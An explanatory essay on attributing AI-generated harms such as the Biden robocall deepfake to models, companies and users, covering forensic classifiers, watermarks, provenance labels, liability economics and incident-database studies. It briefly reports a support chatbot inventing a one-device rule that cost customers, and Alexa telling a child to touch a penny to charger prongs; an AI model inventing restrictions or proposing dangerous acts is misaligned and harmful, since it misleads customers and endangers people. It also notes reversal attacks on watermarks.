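# Why tracing an AI harm to its source so often fails to change behaviour

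## What it means to trace an AI harm, and what can follow

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice. Balasubramaniyan reported in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (2024) that the audio-security company Pindrop had matched the recording to software from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components. The political consultant behind the calls faced criminal charges and a fine, according to the law review article *Deepest Fakes* (2026), while ElevenLabs faced neither and its legal position did not change.

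Attribution, or tracing, means establishing which model, company or person a harm came from. The developer is the company or group that built the AI model or tool. The deployer uses the system or offers it to others, and is often the same company as the developer. The user operates the tool, and may be the one committing the crime. Companies and researchers have put a lot of work into telling these parties apart, partly in the hope that a developer will act if its product is found to have been used in a fraud or a fake. But tracing can change the developer's behaviour only if someone can make it pay or obey, or if it has its own reasons to care about being exposed.

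### Four questions under one word

An investigator who announces a successful attribution may have answered any of these:

1. Which model made the output?
2. Which company built the model?
3. Which person used it?
4. Whose failure made the harm possible?

Identifying the model does not always identify the company. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy can alter the model and run it without the developer. An analyst who recognises the model correctly may then not know whether to name the company that trained it or the one that modified it. Shared watermarks can also leave the source unclear. Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao all put an invisible mark called SynthID into media they generate, and a positive result on Google's public detector means only that the file probably came from some model that uses SynthID, as Rijo explains in *Google's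 SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026).

Knowing which company's tool cloned a voice doesn't identify the person who used it, since a popular generator has millions of customers and the audio does not normally carry the customer's name. Several people can also be involved, with one ordering the fake, another making it and a third sending it out. Conversely, police can find a fraudster through bank records and never learn which tool produced the voice.

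Forensic evidence can do little to settle whose failure made a harm possible, because the answer depends on what each party ought to have done. After matching the Biden call, Balasubramaniyan suggested that voice-cloning companies check that consent to a clone comes from a real human. People who accept the same audio analysis can still disagree about whether the lack of such a check was a failure by the developer. One view is that the person who chose to deceive is responsible for the deception, and that the maker of a general-purpose tool is no more to blame than the maker of the telephone. The opposing view is that the developer failed, because it can easily stop the misuse from being repeated and the victims cannot.

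### Matching an output against known generators

Generators leave small statistical regularities in what they produce. Researchers train a classifier on samples from many generators, then use it to pick the one that a new file most resembles. This now works very well in the laboratory. *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) reached 99.76% accuracy in naming the system behind a clip of synthetic speech when that system was on the list of candidates. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) reached 98.9% among 25 generators and 95.0% on a different set of 27. In *SPRINT*, Yao and Juarez (2025) built an image method to withstand attempts to erase or forge a generator's traces. It picked the right source 99.17% of the time among 12 models, and such attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

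An investigator's list of known generators is unlikely to be complete. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) calls it unrealistic to assume that an investigator has samples from every possible generator, and new ones appear all the time. A classifier can learn to reject unfamiliar sources, with mixed results. In *Anchoring the Unknown*, a system tuned to accept 95% of clips from known sources wrongly accepted only about 2% of clips from unlisted ones. But when *HISPASpoof* (2025), which presents a Spanish-language dataset, withheld two speech systems from training, its classifiers assigned many of the unfamiliar clips to XTTS-v2, a close relative of the withheld XTTS-v1. Confusing the two versions matters if they shipped with different safeguards against misuse.

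Another approach avoids retraining. *Towards Zero-Shot Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Audio-Text Contrastive Retrieval* (2026) describes each speech system in words and looks for the description closest to the clip, so adding a system only takes a new description. Against 298 candidates, the method scored 58.4% on a measure that gives full credit when the right system ranks first, half credit for second place, a third for third, and so on. The right system therefore ranked first at most 58.4% of the time, which is useful for finding a lead but far too weak to support an accusation.

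Compression harms source identification more than the headline accuracies suggest. Audio usually reaches an investigator after a phone network or messaging app has compressed it. In *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness*, Shi (2026) measured the effect of one round of compression using Macro-F1, which averages performance over all candidate sources and runs from 0 to 1. One classifier scored 0.982 on clean speech, but its score fell by 0.535 after MP3 compression at 8 kilobits per second, a very harsh setting. On a second collection, it started at 0.916 and fell by 0.703. Other settings in the same test caused no measurable loss. The exact losses deserve little weight because the test was small (45 and 28 independent groups of clips, with three to five candidate sources at a time) and was run by one independent researcher. Still, a near-perfect score on clean files does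 not establish how far to trust a match on a voicemail recording.

### Watermarks and provenance labels

A watermark is a trace that the developer adds on purpose, unlike the accidental traces used in matching. SynthID changes the pixels of an image, or the frequencies in a recording, in a pattern too faint for people to notice, and a corresponding detector looks for that pattern. The mark can survive screenshots and sharing across several platforms, as it did in a hoax picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell described in The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

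*SynthID-Image* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that a version for partner companies caught 99.72% of marked images under the worst distortions tested, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked ones. Rijo points out that this is Google's own test and does not cover the detector Google opened to the public on October 6, 2026. If someone scans 100,000 files of which 100 carry the mark, a detector with those rates flags nearly all of the 100 and about 100 unmarked files, so a flagged file has only about a 50% chance of carrying the mark. A hit is much stronger evidence when other facts already tie the file to a Google product. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes the underlying statistic as a p-value, the chance of seeing content like this if no watermark were there. A prosecutor would be wrong to present it as the chance that the file is unmarked.

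A negative result shows very little. The file may come from a tool whose maker was not part of the scheme at the time, or editing may have removed the mark. The broadcasters' association EBU (2026) found that SynthID's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image, and cites a Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own pictures after they were cropped.

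Under C2PA, the main industry standard for provenance labels, the generator attaches a record of how the file was made and signs it cryptographically, so that any tampering breaks the signature. The record can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it is easily lost. OpenAI says it uses both so that a signal remains when the label is lost (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). Even an intact label helps only if someone reads it. In March 2026 the news outlet Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Some of the failures occurred because platforms differed in the metadata they recognised. The press-standards body IPTC notes that Instagram identified certain Meta AI images from their metadata, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

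A worse problem is what Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, call a reversal attack, in which someone manipulates the signals so that a real photograph looks synthetic or a synthetic one looks real. Their study for Microsoft recommends linking a signed label to a watermark that can be used to recover the label, and showing the public only results that pass this stronger check. A developer accused based on a watermark alone can reasonably ask whether someone planted it.

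Text is harder to watermark than images because a watermark relies on small arbitrary choices, and a sentence leaves less room for them than a photograph. Computer code leaves even less. Paraphrasing can remove the mark, and short passages can barely hold one. Southern (2026) reports in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* that Anthropic still plans to watermark text from its Claude models, and adds that a missing mark will not show that a human wrote the passage.

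### Records and admissions

The other methods trace people rather than analyse the output. A company that runs its model as an online service usually keeps account logs that record who signed in, from which internet address, what they asked for and what the model produced. When the logs survive, they can tie an output to an account more firmly than any classifier. They cannot show who made the request if the account holder used a false name or a stolen card. Outsiders normally need the company's cooperation or a legal order to see the logs. When someone runs a copied model on a private machine, the developer receives no such logs.

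Telephone traceback follows a call back through the carriers that handled it. Each carrier looks up which one handed it the call, until the trail reaches the company that first put the call on the network, and that company's customer. The method can find a caller who faked the displayed number. It stalls where a carrier keeps poor records or the trail leaves the country, and it gives no information about the software that made the voice.

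Payment records show who bought a subscription or where a victim's money went, until the trail reaches a stolen card or an intermediary who passes the money on. An admission by the company can quickly settle questions that outside analysts would argue over for months, because the company holds the logs. But the company chooses when to make the admission and how to word it, and it can say that "our system was involved" without saying whose failure it was.

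### What an enforcement pathway needs

An enforcement pathway is a way for someone with standing and power to impose a penalty or an order on the identified party. It needs four things at once.

For legal consequences to follow, someone must have standing, which is the legal right to bring a case. That may be a victim with a recognised injury, a prosecutor or a regulator. A rule must also cover what the identified party did. A law against impersonating a candidate covers the person who placed the calls, but it covers the developer of the voice software only if its wording is broad enough. The proof must meet the forum's standard, which is "more likely than not" for most civil claims and "beyond reasonable doubt" for crimes. Finally, there must be a penalty that someone can collect or an order that a court can enforce. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when it cannot or will not pay, and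 an order to delete a model has little effect once other people have copies.

Proof has already caused trouble in court. In September 2026, after a jury acquitted the defendant in New Hampshire's first deepfake prosecution, Sandle's *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (2026) raised the question of how anyone proves that content is AI-generated. Proving which company's model made it is harder still. American federal courts are still working out the more basic question of how to handle fake evidence. The May 2026 papers of U.S. Courts (2026) include a rule that the rule-making committee had drafted but not approved. Under it, a party who calls an item a deepfake would first have to offer enough evidence to support that finding, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. Few judges have met the problem so far. IBTimes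 UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 931 had done so.

A pathway can also stall when everyone knows who the parties are. On August 2, 2026, new duties took effect in California and the European Union that require many AI companies to offer a public detector for their own output. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS then checked thirteen large providers and found that seven, all known companies with public addresses, appeared to have none. Some of the seven may have had a defence, because the check came soon after the start date and the European duties differ between companies.

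### Consequences, and what counts as a change

A successful trace can have legal, commercial or technical consequences, and one kind does not necessarily lead to the others. Legal consequences are charges, fines, judgments, settlements and orders. Commercial consequences are lost customers, staff, investors or partners. The reputational penalty is the part of that commercial loss caused by lower trust, not counting any fine. It tends to be weak for third-party harm, which falls on people who are neither customers nor investors. Someone who gets a fake call, for example, has no subscription to cancel. Technical consequences are changes to the product. A company can pay a fine without changing its software, or fix its software without facing legal action.

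Changes in behaviour also differ in size. The smallest is a narrow patch, which stops one fault or one repeat of an incident. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) noticed that Google's Gemini chatbot seemed to repeat its watermark verdict on the first file in a conversation for every later file. Lead Stories published a warning, and Google soon replied that it had resolved the issue. No authority was involved, but this is about the easiest case there is, because the fix cost little and the fault embarrassed a product that Google was promoting.

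A general safeguard, such as a consent check on every voice clone, whoever the target is, covers a whole class of misuse. Withdrawing a product goes further and costs the developer revenue. The largest change happens across the industry, when competitors that had no part in the incident also change their products because of a law, a shared standard or fear of being next.

A promise counts on this scale only once the product changes. Meta sits on the steering committee of the group behind C2PA, yet Indicator found in March 2026 that Meta did not seem to be adding that group's labels to images and videos from meta.ai. If investigators name a developer that had already scheduled a safeguard, the naming did not cause that safeguard, but outsiders seldom see the schedule.

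## The economics of deterrence when the source is known

Economists predict that a company will respond to a traced harm by adding a safeguard if the safeguard costs less than the company expects to lose without it. The expected loss depends on every step between an investigator's announcement and a payment, and tracing is only one of those steps.

### Expected punishment

The idea comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated offenders as people choosing how to use their time and money. They commit an offence if its expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is higher than that of their alternatives. Becker wrote it as:

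EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

Here Y is the gain from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms, p is the probability of conviction, and U converts money into how much the person values it. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of p and f matters, so doubling the chance of conviction deters as much as doubling the punishment.

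Police and courts are expensive, while a fine only moves money between parties. A government facing offenders who are indifferent to risk could therefore save money by catching very few of them and fining those few enormously. If that worked for AI, better tracing would be unnecessary. But Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is harsh, so raising it can lower the chance that anyone is punished. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar limit on regulators, who find it hard to justify stringent penalties for isolated failures because no system of governance can prevent every failure. A huge fine also does little to deter an offender who cannot pay it.

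Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, built the corresponding model for accidents. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a party that might hurt others chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise:

x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as spending on care, x, rises. An accident causes harm h and leads to a lawsuit with probability q. The party has assets y, so the most it can lose in a lawsuit is min{h, y}, the smaller of the harm and its assets. Shavell notes that a lawsuit may never come because the harm is difficult to trace to its source or is spread across many people. If q or y is zero, spending on care doesn't reduce what the party expects to pay in damages, so it takes no care.

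### The chain from tracing to payment

Shavell's q combines tracing the harm with deciding to sue, and the model takes it for granted that the suit succeeds. For AI harms it helps to separate the steps:

**expected sanction = P(traced) × P(action brought | traced) × P(action succeeds | brought) × P(penalty collected | success) × penalty**

The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the chance that someone brings an action once the source is known. An action can be a lawsuit, a prosecution or a regulator's proceeding.

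If tracing improves and nothing else changes, the expected sanction rises by the improvement multiplied by the other four terms. If any of those four is zero, better tracing does not raise the expected sanction at all.

The chance of legal action can be zero even when everyone knows who caused the harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives an example in which an injurer could spend 1 on care to cut the chance of harm from certainty to 1%. If the harm occurs, the victim loses 100, but a lawsuit would cost 200. The victim therefore has no financial reason to sue, and an injurer who knows this has no financial reason to take care.

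AI makes several of these steps harder. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved. They add that election interference and damage to public information do not translate easily into the physical injuries or property losses that courts compensate. Outsiders also know little about how AI companies test their systems, and Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that this secrecy makes it hard to establish liability after a harm. Contracts divide losses between the deployer and the model's provider but do not cover the person harmed, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

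The terms also affect one another. A stronger forensic match can raise the chance of winning and make a lawyer more willing to take the case, so tracing is worth more than the formula implies when the other terms are held fixed. The chance of action also differs between the parties behind a single product. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, discusses Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup marketed mainly to Westerners, using models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. Ball expects the time and cost of litigation to shape plaintiffs' choices. An American plaintiff would probably find Anthropic the easiest of the three to sue, whoever was most at fault.

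### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, a developer faces a $6 million penalty if its tool causes a certain harm, and a $500,000 safeguard would reliably prevent it.

| Situation | Traced | Action brought | Action succeeds | Penalty collected | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $9,000 |
| Better tracing only | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $40,500 |
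| More action only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $90,000 |
| Better tracing and more action | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $405,000 |
| Better tracing, more action, more success | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | $810,000 |

The safeguard pays for itself only in the last row. At the starting point, even perfect tracing would raise the expected sanction to only $45,000. With the last row's chances of action and success, the safeguard becomes worthwhile once investigators can trace about 56% of harms. The same improvement in a detector adds twenty times as much to the expected sanction there as at the starting point.

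The table covers a single harm, but frequency matters too. The safeguard pays for itself if it prevents 56 harms at $9,000 each, or 13 at $40,500 each. Better tracing alone could therefore change a developer's decision about a very common misuse, such as fraudulent calls, provided that each call carries its own risk of a penalty and a thousand calls are not covered by one fine.

A developer also has to pay to defend lawsuits that it wins. If defending a lawsuit cost $1 million, the starting point would rise by $10,000, which is more than the expected penalty. The fourth row would rise by $450,000 to $855,000, and the safeguard would pay for itself even if the chance of success did not improve. This fits van der Merwe and colleagues' observation that most viable injury claims settle before judgment and that the threat of a long case can strongly influence a company. The deterrent still depends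 on someone being willing and able to sue.

A low expected sanction is not always a failure of the law. By Shavell's standard, the right amount of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, so spending $500,000 to prevent $50,000 of harm would be a waste. Lawsuits are also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) report that it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses, on average, to get one dollar to the victim of a product accident, and they conclude that product liability is often unwarranted where market forces and regulation are already strong. Ball objects that relying on lawsuits would leave the first serious standards for AI to judges and juries who lack expertise, but accepts a useful role for lawsuits over how people deploy and use AI.

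### Parties who cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why a larger penalty can fail to produce more care. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. In the example above, a developer with only $1 million would treat the $6 million penalty as $1 million. Even if a successful action always took all of the developer's assets, the expected sanction in the last row would be $270,000, and the safeguard would cost the developer more than it saved.

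Such a party also has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

Legal scholars have often used "judgment-proof" for people who escape identification as well as for people who cannot pay. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate the two, calling the first kind a "disappearing defendant". Better tracing can help only with the first kind, because identifying defendants does not increase what they can pay.

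Which AI companies are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe) depends on the size of the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Smaller startups probably could not, and OpenAI's position depended on whether investors would put in more money. Trout works for an AI insurance company, and the findings about individual startups may no longer hold because they rely on finances from 2025. The liability for a fake robocall or a single fraud would be tiny next to the assets of any of these large companies, so inability to pay would not explain why they escaped a penalty for harms of that size.

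The problem is more serious for small toolmakers and for the fraudsters themselves. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes startups selling AI legal services as a classic case because many have little money and their contracts often limit what they owe. Trout also discusses a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric, in which a struggling firm may take even less care than its lack of assets would suggest. If poor sales are more likely than a lawsuit to put the firm out of business, spending money on care makes it more likely to fail.

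Shavell considers several remedies. A government can require insurance, or extend liability to wealthier parties who have some control over the injurer. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) argues that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful the client is, but to weaken it when they cannot. An insurer can check whether a voice-cloning company verifies consent, but it would have more trouble judging how diligently the company's staff review suspicious accounts.

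Another remedy is to require the safeguard before any harm occurs. In Shavell's 1983 model, safety regulation works better than liability when the chance of a suit or the injurer's assets are low enough. An inspector can check for a missing safeguard without tracing any harm to the company. But the regulator knows less than each company about the risks that company creates, so a uniform rule will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell finds that combining regulation and liability is best unless liability is very weak.

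### Why it matters who was harmed

Economists have an explanation for why the reputational penalty tends to be weak for third-party harm.

In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell assumes customers care about a product's "full price", the price they pay plus the losses they expect from accidents. If they can see how risky each company's product is, they choose the one with the lowest full price. Companies then take the right amount of care even if the law never makes them pay. If customers know only the average risk across the industry, a careful company cannot charge more than a careless one, so none of them spends anything on care. Tracing can fix this by showing customers which company's product is dangerous, even if no case goes to court.

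Market forces do not deter companies from harming strangers, because customers do not bear the strangers' losses. A subscriber to a voice-cloning service pays the same whether or not another subscriber uses it to deceive someone's grandmother. Trout's review of the economics literature similarly concludes that market forces provide much of the deterrence liability would when customers are hurt, but that liability plays a critical role when outsiders are. Researchers can test this by comparing how much business companies lose after harming customers and after harming outsiders.

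The line between customers and strangers is less clear when companies buy models to build their own products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this relationship. Businesses bear some of the costs when a model they use fails, so they will pay more for a safer one, which gives the developer a reason to invest in safety. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. The passenger was the airline's customer and a stranger to whoever supplied the chatbot's technology, but an airline that has to pay for such mistakes has a reason to demand a better chatbot.

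This route fails when the deployer bears none of the cost, and it is weakest when the developer's paying customer is committing the fraud. The model's analysis of fines also assumes perfect enforcement, so it does not cover cases where enforcement is unlikely.

### Other pressures on a developer

When an AI harm is traced to a named company, legislators can cite the case to argue for stricter regulation. A developer might add a safeguard to head off such a law, especially if a bill is already under discussion and the developer is large enough to bear much of the law's cost. Smaller companies have less incentive, because each pays for its own safeguard while the whole industry benefits from avoiding the law. Trout sees the same problem with the industry's shared reputation, which an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident could badly damage.

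**Insurance.** Before any court rules on a traced harm, an insurer can raise the developer's premium or refuse to renew its policy until it adds a safeguard. But insurers have reason to do this only if they expect to pay claims, so insurance passes on the threat of liability and cannot replace it. Insurance can also weaken deterrence. If the premium does not depend on the developer's precautions, the insurer bears the loss and the developer has less reason to prevent another. Trout reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations.

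AI companies depend on employees who can easily leave, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce noncompete agreements. Trout cites the threat by OpenAI employees to quit in 2023, when the board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. That dispute was not about a traced harm, so it shows that staff have power but not that they would use it on behalf of strangers. Tracing a harm is most likely to influence staff if they did not already know what their product had done.

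**Court orders.** An injunction orders someone to do something or stop doing it. It can change a product without any penalty, and it can work against a company with no money, so the last two terms of the formula don't apply. Someone must still bring the case and win it. A court can then order a company that runs its own online service to block a particular use, which makes tracing valuable even when the victim has no hope of compensation.

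If a competitor will serve the misuser anyway, a safeguard may prevent little harm. That gives a developer less reason to add one if it mainly wants to protect the public, but a developer that fears a penalty still benefits, because the next harm will be traced to someone else. The safeguard may also drive away legitimate customers who dislike the extra checks. If it cost the developer in the last row $400,000 in sales, its total cost would be $900,000 and it would no longer be worthwhile. Tracing works better when it covers all the competitors and they face similar consequences, since customers then gain less by switching.

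Competition can also encourage safeguards once some companies adopt them. According to Kierans and colleagues, American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, so even a voluntary standard can count as evidence against a company that ignored it. In 1932, a court found a tugboat's operators at fault for having no working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of one. Similarly, if one AI company adopts an inexpensive safeguard, a lawsuit against another company that lacks it could be more likely to succeed.

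### Testing the theory

The theory allows for so many possible pressures that it can explain almost anything after the fact. Someone can attribute a product change to the developer's concern for its reputation, or explain a lack of change by saying that the pressure was too weak. For a fair test, researchers need to specify in advance what would count against the theory.

The strongest counterexample would be a developer that adopted an expensive safeguard soon after investigators identified it as the source of a harm, even though the victims were strangers and neither they nor any authority could act against it. The developer must also not have already planned the safeguard or faced serious pressure from customers, staff, insurers or legislators. Several such cases would suggest that exposure can change behaviour through conscience or embarrassment. The theory would also be in doubt if developers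 regularly went without safeguards that cost much less than the penalties they could expect.

Researchers could also study how the same companies respond to better tracing and to better enforcement. If enforcement is weak, the theory predicts little response when tracing improves but the law stays the same. It predicts a larger response when enforcement improves and tracing is already good.

Amazon and the coding company Cursor each responded quickly to an AI failure, but neither case is strong evidence against the theory, because the people affected were customers and the remedies were cheap compared with losing them. In 2021, Amazon's Alexa suggested that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a phone charger, and Amazon changed the software after a public outcry. In 2025, Cursor's support chatbot invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Customers cancelled, and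 the company apologised, issued refunds and promised to label AI-generated replies. Haykel, who describes both incidents, doubts that such ad hoc fixes will be enough as AI agents spread.

Evidence from other industries supports parts of the theory. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that find strong evidence that companies take less care when they cannot pay for the harm, and notes that compulsory insurance can help. Other studies find less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with thin profit margins. This fits the idea that struggling firms care less about liability, but they may just lack money for safety. Greater product liability sometimes has little or no effect on safety. The theory can explain this where customers already reward safer products, but companies ignoring the law would produce the same result.

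Becker cites early studies of seven serious crimes, which found that offences fell when either the probability of conviction or the punishment rose, and that the probability usually had the larger effect. In Becker's model, that larger effect implies that the offenders liked taking risks. A company with lawyers and a board may not share this preference, so we cannot infer from these studies how a developer would weigh a more certain penalty against a larger one.

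Founders may also misjudge the risk. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry full of startups backed by venture capital. In the illustrative example, better tracing raises the chance of paying the penalty from 0.15% to about 0.7%. A founder who treats both as zero will not respond. The same founder might overreact to a lawsuit against a rival, because people tend to overestimate the chance of events that come easily to mind. One well-publicised case could then change more products than the formula predicts.

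## What incident databases record about responses

If the economic theory is right, a company that investigators can name but nobody can penalise will usually carry on as before. Testing this across many cases requires a record of AI harms and of what the companies did afterwards. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) looked for such a record in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI harms. They analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports it held on March 10, 2025, and concluded that knowing who is responsible does not make a response more likely. Their percentages support that conclusion much less than they seem to, although official responses were certainly rare.

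### How incidents reach the database

Anyone can submit a news report through a web form, and editors group the reports about each event into one incident. An incident is an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, so an entry does not establish that the AI was at fault. Editors also record the alleged developer and deployer, and the people harmed.

Incident databases hold a poor sample of AI harms. Journalists favour surprising or controversial stories, contributors submit only a small fraction of those stories, and nearly all the submissions are in English. Most contributors have submitted one report, while a handful have submitted hundreds each. One of the most active told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for more reports on an incident when new articles added nothing or they ran out of time. The number of reports on an incident is therefore a weak measure of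 how much attention it received.

Editors' interests also produce clusters of entries. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. Many came from Kosovo, because Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. At least six others involve Waymo's robotaxis. Atherton warns that such clusters do not show how often harm occurs in a country or at a company.

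Companies could fill some of the gaps, but they rarely do. The AI Incident Database invited them to submit their own responses and promised to praise on its website those that did, but Richards and colleagues found no response that appeared to have come directly from a developer or deployer. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), the database's founder, blames legal liability, because a frank account of an incident could become evidence for a plaintiff. Liability also gives developers a reason to prevent harm, and McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn internal incident records into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. A company that followed this advice could make its product safer without the database recording any change.

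### What the editors tagged

Editors began tagging responses in 2023. They defined a response as a public, official statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. The statement had to acknowledge the incident directly, and could also explain the cause and how the company would prevent a repeat.

The tag appeared on 163 reports across 48 incidents. One incident had 28 of these reports, and 25 incidents had one each. Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports and found that only five met the definition. Their paper gives the total as 64 in one passage and 163 in another, but 163 fits its statement that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the definition.

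Most of the others described what victims, schools, legislators and other outsiders had done. Westfield High School in New Jersey accounts for 21 of them. After fake nude images of pupils circulated there in 2023, parents organised meetings, the police opened an investigation and a 14-year-old pupil went to Washington to lobby for a new law. The police recovered no images, which made it hard to trace who had made them. Although nobody identified the developer, public pressure led New Jersey to promise legislation and two members of Congress to reintroduce a bill that would criminalise sharing such images and require AI tools to label their output.

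Some tagged reports quoted a company answering a journalist or regulator, often to blame someone else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, blamed the articles' supplier. Another company's sepsis-prediction software made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, and the company replied that customers could adjust the model. Such a reply can be fair, since a customer who changes a system's settings may share responsibility for the results.

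The official responses included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within 24 hours of its release. Another was an incident report from a company whose security robot hit a toddler in a shopping centre. Google acknowledged on X that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images. None of these companies could plausibly have denied what happened. They promised to improve but, according to Richards and colleagues, did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

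The tag is given for statements, even when a company apologises and changes nothing, so a fault that is fixed quietly goes untagged. The database therefore cannot show how often a traced harm led to a safeguard.

### Whether a known developer responds more often

Richards and colleagues compared incidents that had a tagged response with the whole database. The developer and deployer were the same party in 45% of all incidents, but only 33% of those with responses. Both were unknown in 9.4% of all incidents, but 29% of those with responses. On these figures, companies seem less likely to respond when it is clear who is responsible.

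The gap between 33% and 45% is small for a group of 48 incidents. It is about 1.6 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves a percentage in a sample of that size. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The gap between 29% and 9.4% is more than four standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. It arises because an unidentified developer cannot make an official statement, so the tagged reports in this group came from other people, and about 80% of the incidents in which both parties were unknown involved deepfakes, which alarmed parents and legislators.

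These deepfake incidents also account for most of the apparent shortfall among known companies. Converting the percentages into approximate numbers of incidents makes this easier to see:

| Developer and deployer | All incidents | With a tagged response | Share with a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same party | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |
| Both unknown | 90 | 14 | 15.5% |
| All other incidents | 439 | 18 | 4.1% |

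Excluding incidents in which both the developer and deployer were unknown, the two were the same party in about 50% of all incidents and 47% of those with responses, a negligible difference.

Timing may have distorted the comparison further. Editors started tagging responses when deepfake incidents were becoming more common, while the full database includes many older incidents from before anyone was looking for responses. Although editors went back and tagged some early cases, including Tay, a fairer comparison would use only incidents added since 2023.

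Both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of the 962 incidents, yet the editors' search found five official responses. The true number must be higher, given how the database collects its reports, but nobody knows by how much. Identifying a company is therefore far from enough to produce an official response that the database's contributors notice, though the data do not show that it makes the company less likely to respond.

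### Who could demand an answer

Richards and colleagues also compared incidents by who suffered the harm. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended its users, but opened an official investigation within a month when it harmed an organisation in a later incident. They suggest that organisations have more power than individual users to make a large technology company respond. This fits the economic theory, because an organisation can often sue or withdraw its business. But the comparison rests on two incidents involving different products and kinds of harm, and Richards and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

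In seven of the incidents with responses, a company had harmed users of a system it both built and deployed. In three, public authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data laws. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial, ranging from a statement of acknowledgement to the temporary removal of a feature. Temporarily removing a feature is still a change to the product, so the line between the two groups isn't sharp. Seven incidents are too few to estimate how much regulation matters, but in some of them the company engaged because an authority already had a law to use.

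Courts had a similar effect on some deployers. Detroit's police changed their rules for facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, but continued to defend the technology.

Richards and colleagues report finding no responses from big technology companies when another business deployed their language models, and suggest that this arrangement may shield developers. Their appendix makes the claim doubtful, because it lists Bing Chat among the systems with different developers and deployers and notes that Bing published a blog post about changes to its safeguards. The same list includes a start-up that tweeted ideas for better safeguards after people abused its tool to imitate celebrities' voices.

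### Repeated incidents at the same companies

A more direct test would follow named companies over time. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It combines three databases into 9,001 incidents and matches 1,901 of them to filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies must disclose in these filings any risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Each matched incident had an identified developer or deployer, so tracing had already succeeded.

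Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Another 23 led to a revised risk disclosure that referred to the technology, product or harm involved. In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. The researchers used AI models to classify the incidents and filings, and a human coder largely agreed with the results on samples of 100.

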